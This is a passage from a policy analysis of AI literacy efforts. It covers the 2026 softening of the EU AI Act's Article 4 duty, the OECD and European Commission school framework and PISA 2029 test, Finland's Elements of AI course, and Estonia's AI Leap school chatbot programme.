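In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, it wanted to replace the duty on companies with encouragement. The Parliament and the member governments instead kept a duty on companies but lowered it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

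| | Article 4 from 2 February 2025 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy | Take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy |
| Level each person must reach | None defined beyond "sufficient" | No duty to guarantee any specific level |
| Who must benefit | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same |
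| What the measures must reflect | People's knowledge and training, the context of use, and those affected | The same |
| Duties of the Commission and member states | None | Support companies, especially smaller ones; the Commission publishes practical examples |
| Role of the AI Board, where member states meet | None | Recommend common objectives |

The change is smaller than it may look, because "to their best extent" meant that companies never had to guarantee a result. But the old text did require a sufficient level of literacy, which gave inspectors a standard to compare with. Suppose an insurer shows all its staff the same one-hour video, and half of its claims handlers still believe that a chatbot's citations are always real. Under the old text, an inspector could object that this level was not sufficient and that the insurer could have done more. Under the new one, the inspector would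 have to show that the video was unsuitable for these staff and this use of AI. That is still possible, because training has to fit the context, but it is harder because the law sets no level to reach.

Under the new duty, member states have to support companies in training their staff, but they don't have to help the public learn about AI, so the gap for affected persons remains. In recital 8, the lawmakers acknowledge that literacy should start with education, continue throughout life, and equip affected persons too. They also suggest that governments could draw on European competence frameworks, including one for schools. But a recital only explains a law, and Article 4 itself gives the loan applicant nothing new.

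### The dispute over the change

The lawmakers' main reason for the amendment was that strict obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and were a burden, particularly on smaller firms. They added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This second point is weak, because the duty exists for companies that would not otherwise train their staff, and those that would lose little from it. The point about small firms is stronger, though the original Article 4 already required much less of a bakery with one chatbot than of a bank.

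In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomes the new text as a pragmatic adjustment that keeps the duty without making employers guarantee each person's competence. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it benefits from keeping the duty, but its point about guarantees is reasonable because a few people may learn nothing even from good training.

The difficulty of measuring AI literacy is a better argument for the change than any of these. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, cites a review of AI literacy tests which found that the validated ones were built for students or the general population. Few had passed more than basic checks, and none had been tested across cultures. Employers had no accepted way to prove that their staff had reached a "sufficient level". Still, the law often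 sets standards of this kind without a validated scale. EU rules on safety at work have required "adequate" training since 1989, and inspectors and courts have had to decide case by case what that means.

The strongest opposition came from the EU's own data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, they recommended keeping the duty on companies, because companies develop and use the systems. They said any new duty on governments should complement it, "not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The final text follows this advice in form, since companies and governments now both have duties. The authorities also objected to the proposed delay to core rules for high-risk systems. The two objections are connected, because a weaker general duty matters more while those stricter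 rules are not yet in place.

The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* makes a broader criticism. Its main example is Grok, an AI system that thousands of people used to create fake nude images of women and children. Several governments and the Commission opened investigations, but the think tank argues that later enforcement cannot replace a public that understands what AI can do, "and what to refuse". It adds that nearly half of the EU's population lacks basic digital skills.

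This is a good argument for educating the public, but not for the old Article 4, which never covered the public. But the women in those pictures had not used Grok and had nothing to refuse. They needed a rule for the people who made and used the system. Regulation 2026/1744, which softened Article 4, also prohibits using AI to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and selling systems that are intended for this or lack reasonable safeguards against it.

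The number of workplaces covered by Article 4 is growing quickly. Interface cites EU statistics showing that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania.

### Who enforces Article 4

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products meet EU rules, supervise and enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Under the Commission's May 2025 timetable, they were to start on 3 August 2026, but the softer wording took effect seven days earlier. The original duty therefore applied for almost 18 months, but these authorities were never due to enforce it. Lawmakers judged it too burdensome before any inspector had applied it, and nobody can know whether it would have worked.

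The authorities also have limited means of enforcing Article 4. Cabral points out that the AI Act's list of fines, in Article 99(3) to (5), does not cover breaches of it. Member states may set their own penalties, so a company could be fined in one country but not in another for the same failure. The National Law Review notes that member states were supposed to have their penalty rules ready by August 2025. The Netherlands was still consulting the public on its enforcement law until 1 June 2026, according to SAIG's *News & updates* (2026), a timeline of AI literacy law.

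Companies do not need a certificate to show that they comply. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission advised them to keep internal records of what they had done, and warned that giving staff a system's instructions might not be enough. Interface proposes three levels of training: general awareness for all staff, knowledge of particular systems for those who have to use them, and deep knowledge for those who oversee high-risk ones. It opposes certificates for now because they could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. Its own scheme partly shares this problem, since the lowest level requires only a record of the training, which shows attendance but not learning.

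Someone harmed by an untrained employee can also go to court. Suppose a loan officer with no training approves a model's mistaken rejection, and the applicant loses the house she wanted to buy. She would have to prove her loss and show that the officer would have noticed the mistake with proper training. Cabral expects such proof to be a major obstacle. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make it easier in some cases to show that a defect caused the damage. But Cabral doubts that courts would treat poor staff training as a defect.

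Data protection law may put more pressure on employers. A company that feeds personal data into an AI system must be able to show that it handles the data lawfully, and Cabral argues that this may require staff training. Data protection authorities can impose large fines, and the July 2026 amendment did not affect that power.

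## The OECD and European Commission school framework and the PISA 2029 test

The Council of Europe left governments to review their own progress on AI literacy, but the OECD can compare them with one another through PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. On 18 June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission published a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, and in 2029 PISA is due to test media and AI literacy for the first time. Neither binds any state, but a bad PISA result gets more press coverage than a late report to UNESCO.

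### Four domains and 57 lessons

The framework, the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), has 19 competences in four domains:

| Domain | Competences | What pupils learn to do | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Notice AI, check its output and judge its effects | Checking AI-generated restaurant tips for their own town |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI tools | Comparing their ideas for an assignment with AI-generated ones |
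| Manage AI | 4 | Decide which work to give to AI | Making the same product with and without AI |
| Shape AI | 4 | Examine AI systems and improve them | Designing a model that warns neighbours with asthma of health risks |

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, and each level comes with a short classroom scenario, for 57 scenarios in total. Many of them need no computer. In one, which a school without electricity could run, pupils direct a classmate who plays a robot and sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules. They then give the classmate pictures that fit none of the rules, and discuss how a system could use patterns in collected data to sort better. The exercise teaches the difference between a program that follows instructions and one that learns from examples.

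The framework requires less technical skill than UNESCO's, which includes some AI programming for every student. Even under Shape AI, the most technical domain, students mostly compare, discuss and plan. Only the asthma lesson has them design or modify a model and test it.

Taking part in decisions about AI is again the weakest area. Advanced pupils debate whether AI should be used at all for tasks such as moderating online content or allocating resources, and look for policies that would limit the environmental damage from data centres. But none of the 19 competences is about influencing a real decision, so Lund and Teel's complaint about official frameworks applies here too.

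### Deciding whether to use AI at all

The first competence under Manage AI is to "decide whether to use AI systems based on the nature of the task". At the basic level, pupils follow their teacher's guidance and match tools to schoolwork, for example by using an AI tool for summarising and a search engine for research.

At the intermediate level, the teacher labels the corners of the room "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" and "Not Sure", and calls out everyday tasks. Suppose the task is writing to a grandmother whose husband has just died. Most of the class goes to "Human Only", but a boy who struggles with spelling chooses "AI-Supported" because he wants a letter without mistakes. The pupils defend their choices to each other and change corners if someone convinces them. A girl might tell the boy that his grandmother would rather have his own words, even misspelt.

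Advanced pupils divide essay writing into steps: choosing a topic, finding evidence, organising the arguments, drafting, revising and proofreading. They work out which steps AI could help with and which need their own voice and reasoning, then check their plan against the school's rules on AI. They should also weigh the ethical implications, so a pupil could decline to use AI on ethical grounds, however well it works.

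The framework's announcement confirms that this is deliberate. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, writes that pupils should learn when not to use AI, and that "refusal or limitation can be a responsible and informed choice". This and the Council of Europe's recommendation are among the clearest official statements of support for informed refusal.

The competence has two weaknesses. Its title is about whether to use AI, but pupils at the basic level match tools to tasks, so they learn which tool to use before they learn that they could use none. The competence also treats pupils only as users. If the teacher called out "choosing who gets the last place on the school trip", the AI system would be ranking the pupils themselves, and they could not opt out by walking to the "Human Only" corner. Other lessons cover AI that affects people who did not choose it, such as face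 recognition that works less well for some groups. But none of the 57 lessons shows pupils how to contest a decision, or what they can do if their school has bought an AI tutor that they do not want to use.

### What changed after 2,000 comments

The OECD and the Commission published a draft in May 2025, and more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on it. According to Rowe, they asked for a flexible resource that teachers could use straight away rather than an additional subject. The draft already had sample scenarios for primary and secondary schools, as AVID Open Access' *An AI Literacy Framework* describes. The final text adds the three levels, a scenario for each, lessons without devices, and longer model activities.

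Commenters also wanted more about pupils' well-being and control over their own lives, so the final version says more about reflecting on one's own thinking and limiting one's use of AI. In one advanced lesson, pupils study screenshots of chatbots and apps to find features that may be designed to keep them hooked, such as counts of consecutive days of use or replies that agree with everything. The drafters also renamed the fourth domain from designing AI to shaping it, which suits the lessons better because few pupils build a system in them.

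Schools can spread AI literacy across existing subjects more easily than they can find hours for a new one, but it could then be neglected, as UNESCO warns can happen with media and information literacy.

### What PISA 2029 is to measure

PISA 2029 will focus on reading, with shorter tests in science and mathematics. Media and AI literacy will be its "innovative domain", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA)*. According to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*, PISA has included such an extra test since 2012, and each round has covered a different skill, such as creative thinking in 2022. If the OECD keeps to this pattern, countries will have no later results to compare with their 2029 results in media and AI literacy.

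The OECD had released a first draft of the plan for the test by February 2026, as Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* reported. In it, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, define media and AI literacy as the competences people need to deal effectively, ethically and responsibly with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. They divide it into five:

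- *analyse and evaluate*, which means judging the purpose, bias, relevance and credibility of content made by people or AI (a quarter of the test time);
- *create*, which means choosing content and a format that suit a purpose (another quarter);
- *access and use*, *participate and collaborate*, and *reflect and act ethically and responsibly*, which share the remaining half.

Short tasks will mostly be multiple-choice or brief written answers. In longer ones, students will work on a simulated computer with several tools. In the draft's main example, the student plays a journalist. Her manager sends her a trending news story in a chat window and asks whether the newspaper can publish it. She opens the story, types keywords into a simulated search engine, reads several of the pages it finds, and checks who wrote them. She then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate,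 with links and evidence. Some stories may be true, so a student who distrusts everything should not do well.

This is a good test of media literacy, which schools should teach, but AI appears only afterwards, when the student might use a simulated AI tool to make a picture or polish a caption for a social media post. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that the school framework goes further into how different AI systems work and how people use them outside the media. A student could probably get a high score without knowing that employers use AI to rank job applicants, and a minister could then cite high scores as evidence that the country's teenagers understand AI.

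Some of the proposed short tasks would be hard to score. One, "To Use AI or Not?", describes several situations and asks students in which of them they would use a system such as a chatbot. Pupils in the four-corners lesson can disagree and both have good reasons, but a test needs a scoring rule, and the draft does not explain which answers would earn marks. A student who refuses in every situation might have an informed objection to how companies collect data, or she might know nothing about AI, and her answers would be the same either way. Asking for her reasons would help, but marking reasons in dozens of languages is slower and harder. The draft also warns that students' answers to abstract multiple-choice questions may not match how they would really act.

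In another task, students must tell whether images are AI-generated and explain how they know. By 2029 it may be impossible to tell by eye, in which case the right answer would be to look for the image's source. A third difficulty is the draft's statement that large language models do not "understand" the information they process. Philosophers still dispute this, so it should not become a question with one correct answer. The school framework has a similar sentence, though it does not claim, as the Council of Europe's leaflet does, that AI cannot reason.

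Students will also fill in a questionnaire about their habits, their attitudes to AI and what their schools have taught them about it. Their answers may be more useful to governments than the scores. For example, if hardly any students in a country reported ever having had a lesson on AI, its ministry would know that schools were not teaching its AI curriculum.

The OECD intends to revise the plan after a pilot study and a field trial. A definite list of countries taking the media and AI test is hard to find. More than 90 take part in PISA as a whole, according to the OECD, but they can opt out of the innovative domain, the part to which this test belongs. In 2022, when the innovative domain was creative thinking, 64 of 81 countries and economies took that test.

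### How a ranking steers curricula

PISA's influence comes from publicity. It does not affect students' grades, and the OECD has no power over any country's schools. The OECD points out that ministers scrutinise the results and newspapers put them on their front pages. Germany's results, published in December 2001, were below average and caused a public outcry. Within about three years, the German states had agreed on common education standards, and the federal government was paying to expand all-day schools.

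A test can also change teaching before anyone takes it. Officials who want a good result in 2029 have to decide soon what 15-year-olds should learn, and the draft offers them a ready-made list, with suggested activities for eight school subjects. *Beyond Reading and Math* (Wong), an article from an organisation of Southeast Asian education ministers, already presents the test as a guide to future education policy. The introduction to *AI Literacy in PISA 2029*, an article by the OECD's director for education (Schleicher, 2026), goes further and describes the test as bringing AI literacy into "global educational standards".

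This influence could do some good. A country whose AI lessons only teach pupils to write prompts might add lessons on checking sources, a skill that makes up much of the test. But ministries tend to neglect what a test leaves out. The PISA draft covers civic participation online and judging who benefits from a message, but a two-hour computer test cannot show whether pupils can help decide on their own school's software.

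### Testing before there is agreement

Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), education researchers in Canada, Italy and Britain, object to the whole timetable in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push to test*. They argue that the OECD is about to measure something nobody has properly defined, and that it would impose a single understanding of AI literacy on school systems with different cultures and leave schools to implement it. They cite Ben Williamson, an expert on digital education, who argues that building a system to measure AI literacy will also make it a central aim of schooling, and they expect other subjects to suffer.

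The OECD's own documents support much of this. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues concede that media literacy has an established body of knowledge, while AI literacy is a relatively new field. Their draft for the test relies on the 2025 version of the school framework because the final version came out four months later. Even in June 2026, the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* listed the lack of a shared definition among the problems.

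The finished framework also shows signs of haste. It labels each competence with the knowledge, skills and attitudes involved. Apparently through a copying error, the competence on copyright and authenticity has the same labels as the one on making prototypes, including "collaboration", "creativity" and "curious" but not "responsible".

The critics' argument about access to AI is weaker. Couture and colleagues thought it misguided to expect informed comment from teachers and the public before AI had become widely accessible, but by May 2025 ChatGPT had been publicly available for two and a half years, and the Commission reports that 68% of teenagers use AI. The critics' argument about teachers' time is stronger. They quote Canadian figures in which nearly 80% of educators say they are struggling to cope and 95% worry that staff shortages harm students. Preparing for a new test would take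 time from these teachers' other work.

The OECD answers that governments are already introducing media and AI literacy programmes, so somebody should find out whether they work. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues call it essential to monitor the effects of such programmes continuously. This is a serious point, since neither UNESCO's texts nor the European ones provide a common measure. The European Commission can reply to the charge of imposing one model on everyone that it encourages schools to adapt the framework to their circumstances. That reply works for the framework but not for the test, which has to be largely the same everywhere for the results to be comparable.

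Much of the disagreement is about the ranking rather than the research. The OECD could run the test in 2029, publish what students got right and what they had been taught, and withhold the league table until researchers know what the scores mean. Newspapers might still build their own table from the averages, but the OECD would not have endorsed it.

### Do the frameworks push teachers aside?

Robertson and Martini, two of the same critics, went on to study the frameworks themselves. In *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, they argue that the frameworks adapt society to generative AI when they should do the reverse. In their reading, pupils become "cybernetic" co-producers of knowledge, who prompt an AI system, react to its output and prompt it again, while teachers are left with basic monitoring. They argue that the OECD and Commission framework especially turns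 schools into places where companies can test their systems and extract value.

Robertson and Martini reached these conclusions with text mining and network text analysis. A program counts how often words occur and which words occur close together, then draws them as a network. The more links a word has to other words, the closer it sits to the centre, so a text in which "teachers" rarely appears near "learning" or "decide" would seem to give teachers a minor role. The researchers interpret the patterns using the political theorist Bob Jessop's idea that institutions favour some people and strategies over others.

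*Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), published by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, describes a study comparing three documents: UNESCO's framework for students, its framework for teachers, and the OECD and Commission framework. The study appears to have used the draft of the OECD and Commission framework. An April 2026 conference abstract, *Interrogating the Hyperbole Machine*, covers the same three documents and dates the OECD text to 2025. The final version did not exist until June, so the study can't show whether the criticism still applies.

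Couture and colleagues had earlier counted words in the draft, the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025). They found that it mentioned teachers 10 times, schools nine times, learners or students about 126 times and AI 442 times. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a list of what pupils should learn about AI will mostly mention pupils and AI. The draft's contents page also lists a section called "The Role of Educators", which a count of the word "teachers" would miss.

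The final text partly addresses the complaint about teachers. A teacher appears in 19 of the 57 classroom scenarios, and usually does more than monitor. For example, she chooses the AI-generated accounts of a historical event that pupils will check, leads the discussion about a chatbot's persuasive tricks, or sets the rules for using a tool. In the other 38, pupils seem to run the lesson without a teacher, though that may just be because the scenarios are short. All 19 competences are for pupils, so a ministry deciding what teachers should know has to look elsewhere, for example to UNESCO's framework for teachers.

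*Mapping AI literacy frameworks* used a different method and reached a more favourable result. It examined the metaphors in 18 frameworks and found that they mostly present the teacher as a designer and guide, and the student as an analyst, citizen or creator. Both findings can be true, because a framework can describe teachers in flattering terms and still give them little to decide.

The charge that schools become testing grounds is harder to judge from the framework's wording alone. The competence on declining AI counts against it, as do the lessons without devices, such as sorting paper pictures of rubbish, which give companies no data. But several lessons under Create with AI have pupils use image or text generators, and none of that domain's four competences covers what happens to the data they enter. Whether companies exploit those data depends on the contracts schools sign and the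 law that applies. Researchers would have to read the contracts and check what the software sends to its makers.

### CodeAI and its donors

The OECD and the Commission wrote the framework with support from CodeAI, an American non-profit known until recently as Code.org. It started in 2013 as a campaign to bring programming into schools, and its large donors have included Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. CodeAI also leads TeachAI, an initiative that advises schools and governments on AI in education. Couture and colleagues note that TeachAI's advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, alongside public agencies and non-profit groups.

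TeachAI was closely involved from the start. In April 2025, it announced that the framework would have "measurable competencies" and contribute to PISA 2029 (TeachAI, 2025). According to AVID Open Access, people commented on the draft through a survey on TeachAI's website. TeachAI has AI companies among its advisers, so a group advised by these companies hosted the consultation on what children should learn about their products. The draft PISA test also names Code.org's "Hour of AI" as an example of an AI literacy activity.

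None of this proves that companies changed the text. CodeAI has years of experience writing computing lessons, which makes it an obvious partner for such a project, and the European Commission presents it as one of several international experts who contributed. The industry would also be unlikely to ask for some of the content, which teaches pupils that companies may build AI systems to serve their own interests, that data centres use a lot of energy and water, and that chatbots may flatter people to keep them talking.

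Industry influence might show more in what the framework leaves out. None of the competences covers market power, how schools should choose products, or what the law requires of AI companies. The Create with AI domain assumes that pupils will use AI tools, and its subtitle calls AI "a creative partner". The framework also encourages schools that lack the equipment or staff for Shape AI to look for outside partners, and for many schools the easiest partner to find will be a technology company with free materials. These choices all have innocent explanations. For example, the drafters may have thought procurement too dull for children, and most teenagers already use AI tools.

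The PISA test is better protected from industry influence at the drafting stage. Its expert group, six academics from universities in Canada, Germany, the United States and Britain, wrote the draft with two OECD officials. They are also more direct about the industry. They want students to understand, among other things, that economic and political interests drive technology companies, and that these companies influence how people find, create and share information. One of their sample questions asks who benefits from a message, "including AI companies". It would be easier to tell who benefits from the school framework if the OECD and the Commission published each company's comments on the draft beside the changes they made.

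## Finland's public course and Estonia's school programme

Finland had been teaching the public about AI for eight years when the OECD and the Commission published their framework. In May 2018, the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, opened Elements of AI, a free online course on how AI works. Estonia works through its schools with AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a programme that began in September 2025. It gives AI tools to upper-secondary students and their teachers, and trains the teachers. AI Leap explains less about how AI works than Elements of AI, which does not provide tools.

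### A course for one per cent of Finns

The organisers of Elements of AI wanted to reach one per cent of Finland's population, or about 55,000 people. The course had six chapters when it opened: what counts as AI, how computers solve problems by searching through possible moves, probability, machine learning, neural networks, and the effects of AI on society. Students don't have to program, but they need some arithmetic. To earn a certificate, they must complete at least 90 per cent of the exercises and get half of them right.

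One exercise concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose 50 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the scan flags 40 of them. It also flags 10% of the 950 healthy women, or 95. A woman with a positive result therefore has only about a 30% chance of having cancer (40 out of 135), although the scan detects 80% of cancers. The same arithmetic applies to systems used to detect welfare fraud, such as the Dutch government's SyRI.

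This calculation is a good example of knowledge that lasts. The course covered much less of the practical side because it opened four years before ChatGPT, and it left bias, privacy and faked images to its final chapter.

Sign-ups in Finland passed the one per cent target before the end of 2019. That December, as its EU presidency ended, Finland offered to translate the course into all the EU's official languages. It aimed to reach one per cent of EU citizens, more than four million people, by the end of 2021. By 2023 the course had a little over a million sign-ups worldwide, so the European effort fell far short.

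Signing up for the course takes a minute, but finishing it takes weeks. By the start of 2019, about 10,000 people worldwide had finished, far fewer than the organisers' target of 55,000 Finns. Recent completion figures are hard to find, especially by country.

### Who volunteers to learn about AI

The organisers reported that about 40% of participants were women, more than double the usual share in computer science courses. This is an achievement, but a voluntary course still tends to attract people who are already curious, have free evenings and are comfortable studying online. Finnish employers also encouraged their staff to enrol, which helped office workers more than pensioners or the unemployed. The people who most need to know that software may be used to assess them are probably among the least likely to sign up.

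Self-selection also makes it hard to tell what such a course achieves. If its graduates score 70% on a quiz about AI and other Finns score 45%, some or all of that gap may have existed before the course began, and people who found the course difficult or dull will have dropped out before the quiz. Comparing attitudes has the same problem, because people who finish a course on AI probably liked the subject to begin with.

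The organisers could get around this without turning anyone away by sending personal invitations to 10,000 Finns chosen at random, then testing them and another 10,000 who got no invitation. Such evaluations are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether Elements of AI made Finns better at judging AI, or more willing to accept or refuse it.

### What AI Leap gives to schools

A school programme can avoid much of this problem, because teenagers are in school whether or not AI interests them. Estonia's AI Leap takes its name from Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to the country's schools in the 1990s. According to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), AI Leap's backers included the president's digital advisers, the education ministry and founders of the technology companies Skype and Wise.

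Participation is voluntary for schools, but 154 of Estonia's 156 upper-secondary schools joined in the first year, according to slides by the programme's director (Visak, 2026, *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*). Those schools have about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Visak told GovInsider that the organisers started with this age group because its curriculum is flexible (*Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*).

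Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written for public servants, gives the first year's budget as €4 million. The ministry was to pay half, and private partners, including the telecoms company Telia, the other half. Visak's slides put private support at "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters. Unless the exact figure was close to €2 million, the private half either fell short or was partly given as goods and services. OpenAI and Google supply the AI tools.

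Teachers got access first, with free premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. Schools set up study circles in which teachers compare what works in their lessons. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* had reported that the law did not allow schools to use the planned app and that students did not want it. An amendment in December 2025 removed the legal barrier, and students got access in late January 2026, almost five months into the school year.

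Their app, Iti, is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu. Apolitical gives the example of a student who asks for an essay on the Greek gods. Iti asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, so that she has to think about the task before getting help, whereas ordinary ChatGPT just writes the essay. The developers test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it helps students plan and asks them to explain their reasoning. Its answers are brief and, except in language lessons, always in Estonian. It can also detect signs of distress in a chat and refer the student to Estonian support services.

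The organisers required that nobody use students' conversations to train the underlying model. This fits UNESCO's Recommendation, which forbids the misuse of learners' data, but the requirement covers only training. The University of Tartu is using students' chat logs to study the app's effects, together with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI is thus helping to evaluate its own product, and schools need to know exactly which records the company can see. According to AI Leap's online summary of a risk assessment it commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, schools may have limited means to meet their legal obligations and protect students' rights.

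### The first year

Visak's figures for May 2026 show that both groups missed the programme's targets for use:

| | Students (Iti) | Teachers (ChatGPT) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 | – |
| Opened one | 12,417 (62%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Used it that month, as a share of those who had opened one | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |
| Used it that month, as a share of those invited | 29% | 41% | – |

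The last row, calculated from Visak's numbers, is the most useful for judging reach. Seven in ten students entitled to use the app did not use it that month. Because students decide for themselves whether to open Iti, its users are again self-selected, even within schools.

In a survey in the spring, students rated their overall satisfaction with the app at 3.07, against a target of 4.2. Only 20% were keen to recommend it, and the recommendation score of −27.5 implies that nearly half were likely to advise against it. These numbers are rough because only 182 students took part. Some praised Iti for behaving like an assistant teacher. Others complained that it asked too many questions, that its default Estonian was confusing when they were studying a foreign language, or that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

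The first complaint is about something the designers intended. An app that makes students do their own thinking will rarely be as popular as one that does their homework, so low satisfaction shows that Iti has a strong free competitor, not that it teaches badly. For a master's thesis, *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, Kivi (2026) interviewed seven mathematics teachers, who described the same problem. Their students used AI widely, but mostly to get answers fast, and few had taken to Iti's step-by-step approach.

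Schools also differed greatly. In *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, AI Leap intern Helis Luks describes interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. At some schools people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Most students were neutral or wary about AI, and some feared that using it would make them stupid or look unable to cope alone. The largest group cared mainly about results and trusted AI's answers, but checked them.

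Teachers changed faster than students. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), Piret Oppi, who manages the programme, recalls a study from around the end of 2024 in which 47% of teachers had never used AI in their work. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 teachers, 95% had used it. According to Visak, teachers saved an average of 1.8 hours a week, and the share who had changed their homework because of AI rose from 66% in the autumn to 71% in the spring. Only 31% had changed how they assess students. Oppi points out that a teacher who grades only the final answer can't tell whether the student understood the problem or an AI system solved it.

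Nobody yet knows whether students learned more. The Tartu study is a randomised trial with more than 9,000 students, so it should avoid comparing keen users with everyone else. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, while Visak's plan puts interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the main results a year later.

Evidence from elsewhere is mildly encouraging. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) summarises a review that found educational AI tools generally lead to better learning than general-purpose ones. The review also warned that AI can improve students' performance without improving their learning. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports promising early results from a randomised study of a similar study mode in ChatGPT, but the participants were just over 300 college students,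 and OpenAI sells the product.

### Access to a chatbot and understanding of AI

The main objection to AI Leap is that access to a chatbot does not amount to an understanding of AI. Ilona Tragel, a professor at the University of Tartu, made a related point in ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?*. She said "we have started from the wrong end" and thought the planners should have begun with the knowledge, skills and attitudes that students now need before discussing how to teach them.

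What students receive largely supports the objection. The programme's original plan promised to strengthen their AI competencies. But the aims for students that Visak (2025) set out that October included equal access to the app and better knowledge of school subjects. Both are worthwhile, but neither requires students to learn anything about AI.

The programme trains teachers more seriously. Oppi insists that teachers need more than the ability to write a prompt, and must understand what AI is, how it works and where its limits lie. A well-trained teacher may pass this on to students, but AI Leap largely leaves that to the teacher. The research won't show whether it happens. Apolitical lists the trial's outcomes as learning, motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation, and doesn't mention what students know about AI. Even an excellent result would show only that a guided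 chatbot helps teenagers study, which is not the same as AI literacy.

The Centre for Ethics seems to have overlooked the same gap. Its list of 12 risks doesn't include students using AI every day without understanding it, though it does mention students treating AI as if it were human. Other risks on the list include weaker relationships between teachers and students, rising prices, and a foreign supplier whose app conveys values that conflict with Estonia's.

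AI Leap does better at involving students in decisions, a part of AI literacy that official frameworks tend to neglect. Between March and May 2026, it worked with two national youth organisations to hold discussions with 950 students at 18 schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that young people want clear agreements on the use of AI, and that the students most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates. The organisers published a detailed account in July. Fewer than 5% of the programme's students took part, but they discussed how their own schools should use AI.

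Teachers could also use the app for a good lesson about AI, which would take an hour and cost nothing extra. The class would put the same homework question to Iti and to ordinary ChatGPT. Iti would ask what the student had tried so far, and ChatGPT would probably solve the problem. The students could then work out why two products built on the same technology behave so differently, who decided how each should respond, and what a company gains when its chatbot answers at once.

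### "They already use it"

The organisers reply that students were using AI long before the programme began, so schools can only choose whether to guide them. They have good evidence of this earlier use. Granström and Oppi's *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* surveyed 15,631 Estonian students in grades 6 to 12 in 2024. About 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning, as had 74% of the older pupils in basic school, which ends with grade 9. The organisers add that unguided use could widen the gap between students, because strong learners use AI to get ahead while weaker ones let it think for them.

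Markeviciute (2026), in *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, argues that students learn best from active practice rather than occasional lectures on the ethics and dangers of AI. She also warns ministries against simply buying licences for one company's tool, and praises Estonia for using several companies' tools and supporting its teachers.

This is a convincing argument against banning AI from schools, but a weaker defence of the app, because most of the students who needed guidance carried on without Iti. Teaching can also combine practice with explanation, as swimming lessons do when the instructor explains currents. An Estonian experiment on over-reliance has tested the separate question of whether explanation makes students less likely to follow a wrong answer.

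The reply also applies to younger pupils, but the programme treats them differently. AI Leap expanded to vocational and basic schools in September 2026, but basic school pupils still have no access to Iti. Visak acknowledges in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that these pupils use AI on a massive scale, saying "We are not blind." Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study because it did not expect primary pupils to have the necessary critical thinking yet (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

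That is a good reason to keep a chatbot away from a ten-year-old, but not to delay teaching her about AI, since many lessons on how AI learns and goes wrong don't need a chatbot. AI Leap plans to offer tools and training to up to 15,000 basic-school teachers in 2026/27, who could then teach such lessons. For older students, it plans to make Iti more flexible and adapt it to the Estonian curriculum. This is a sensible response to their complaints, as long as the app doesn't become another way to get quick answers.

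### Estonia turns to its adults

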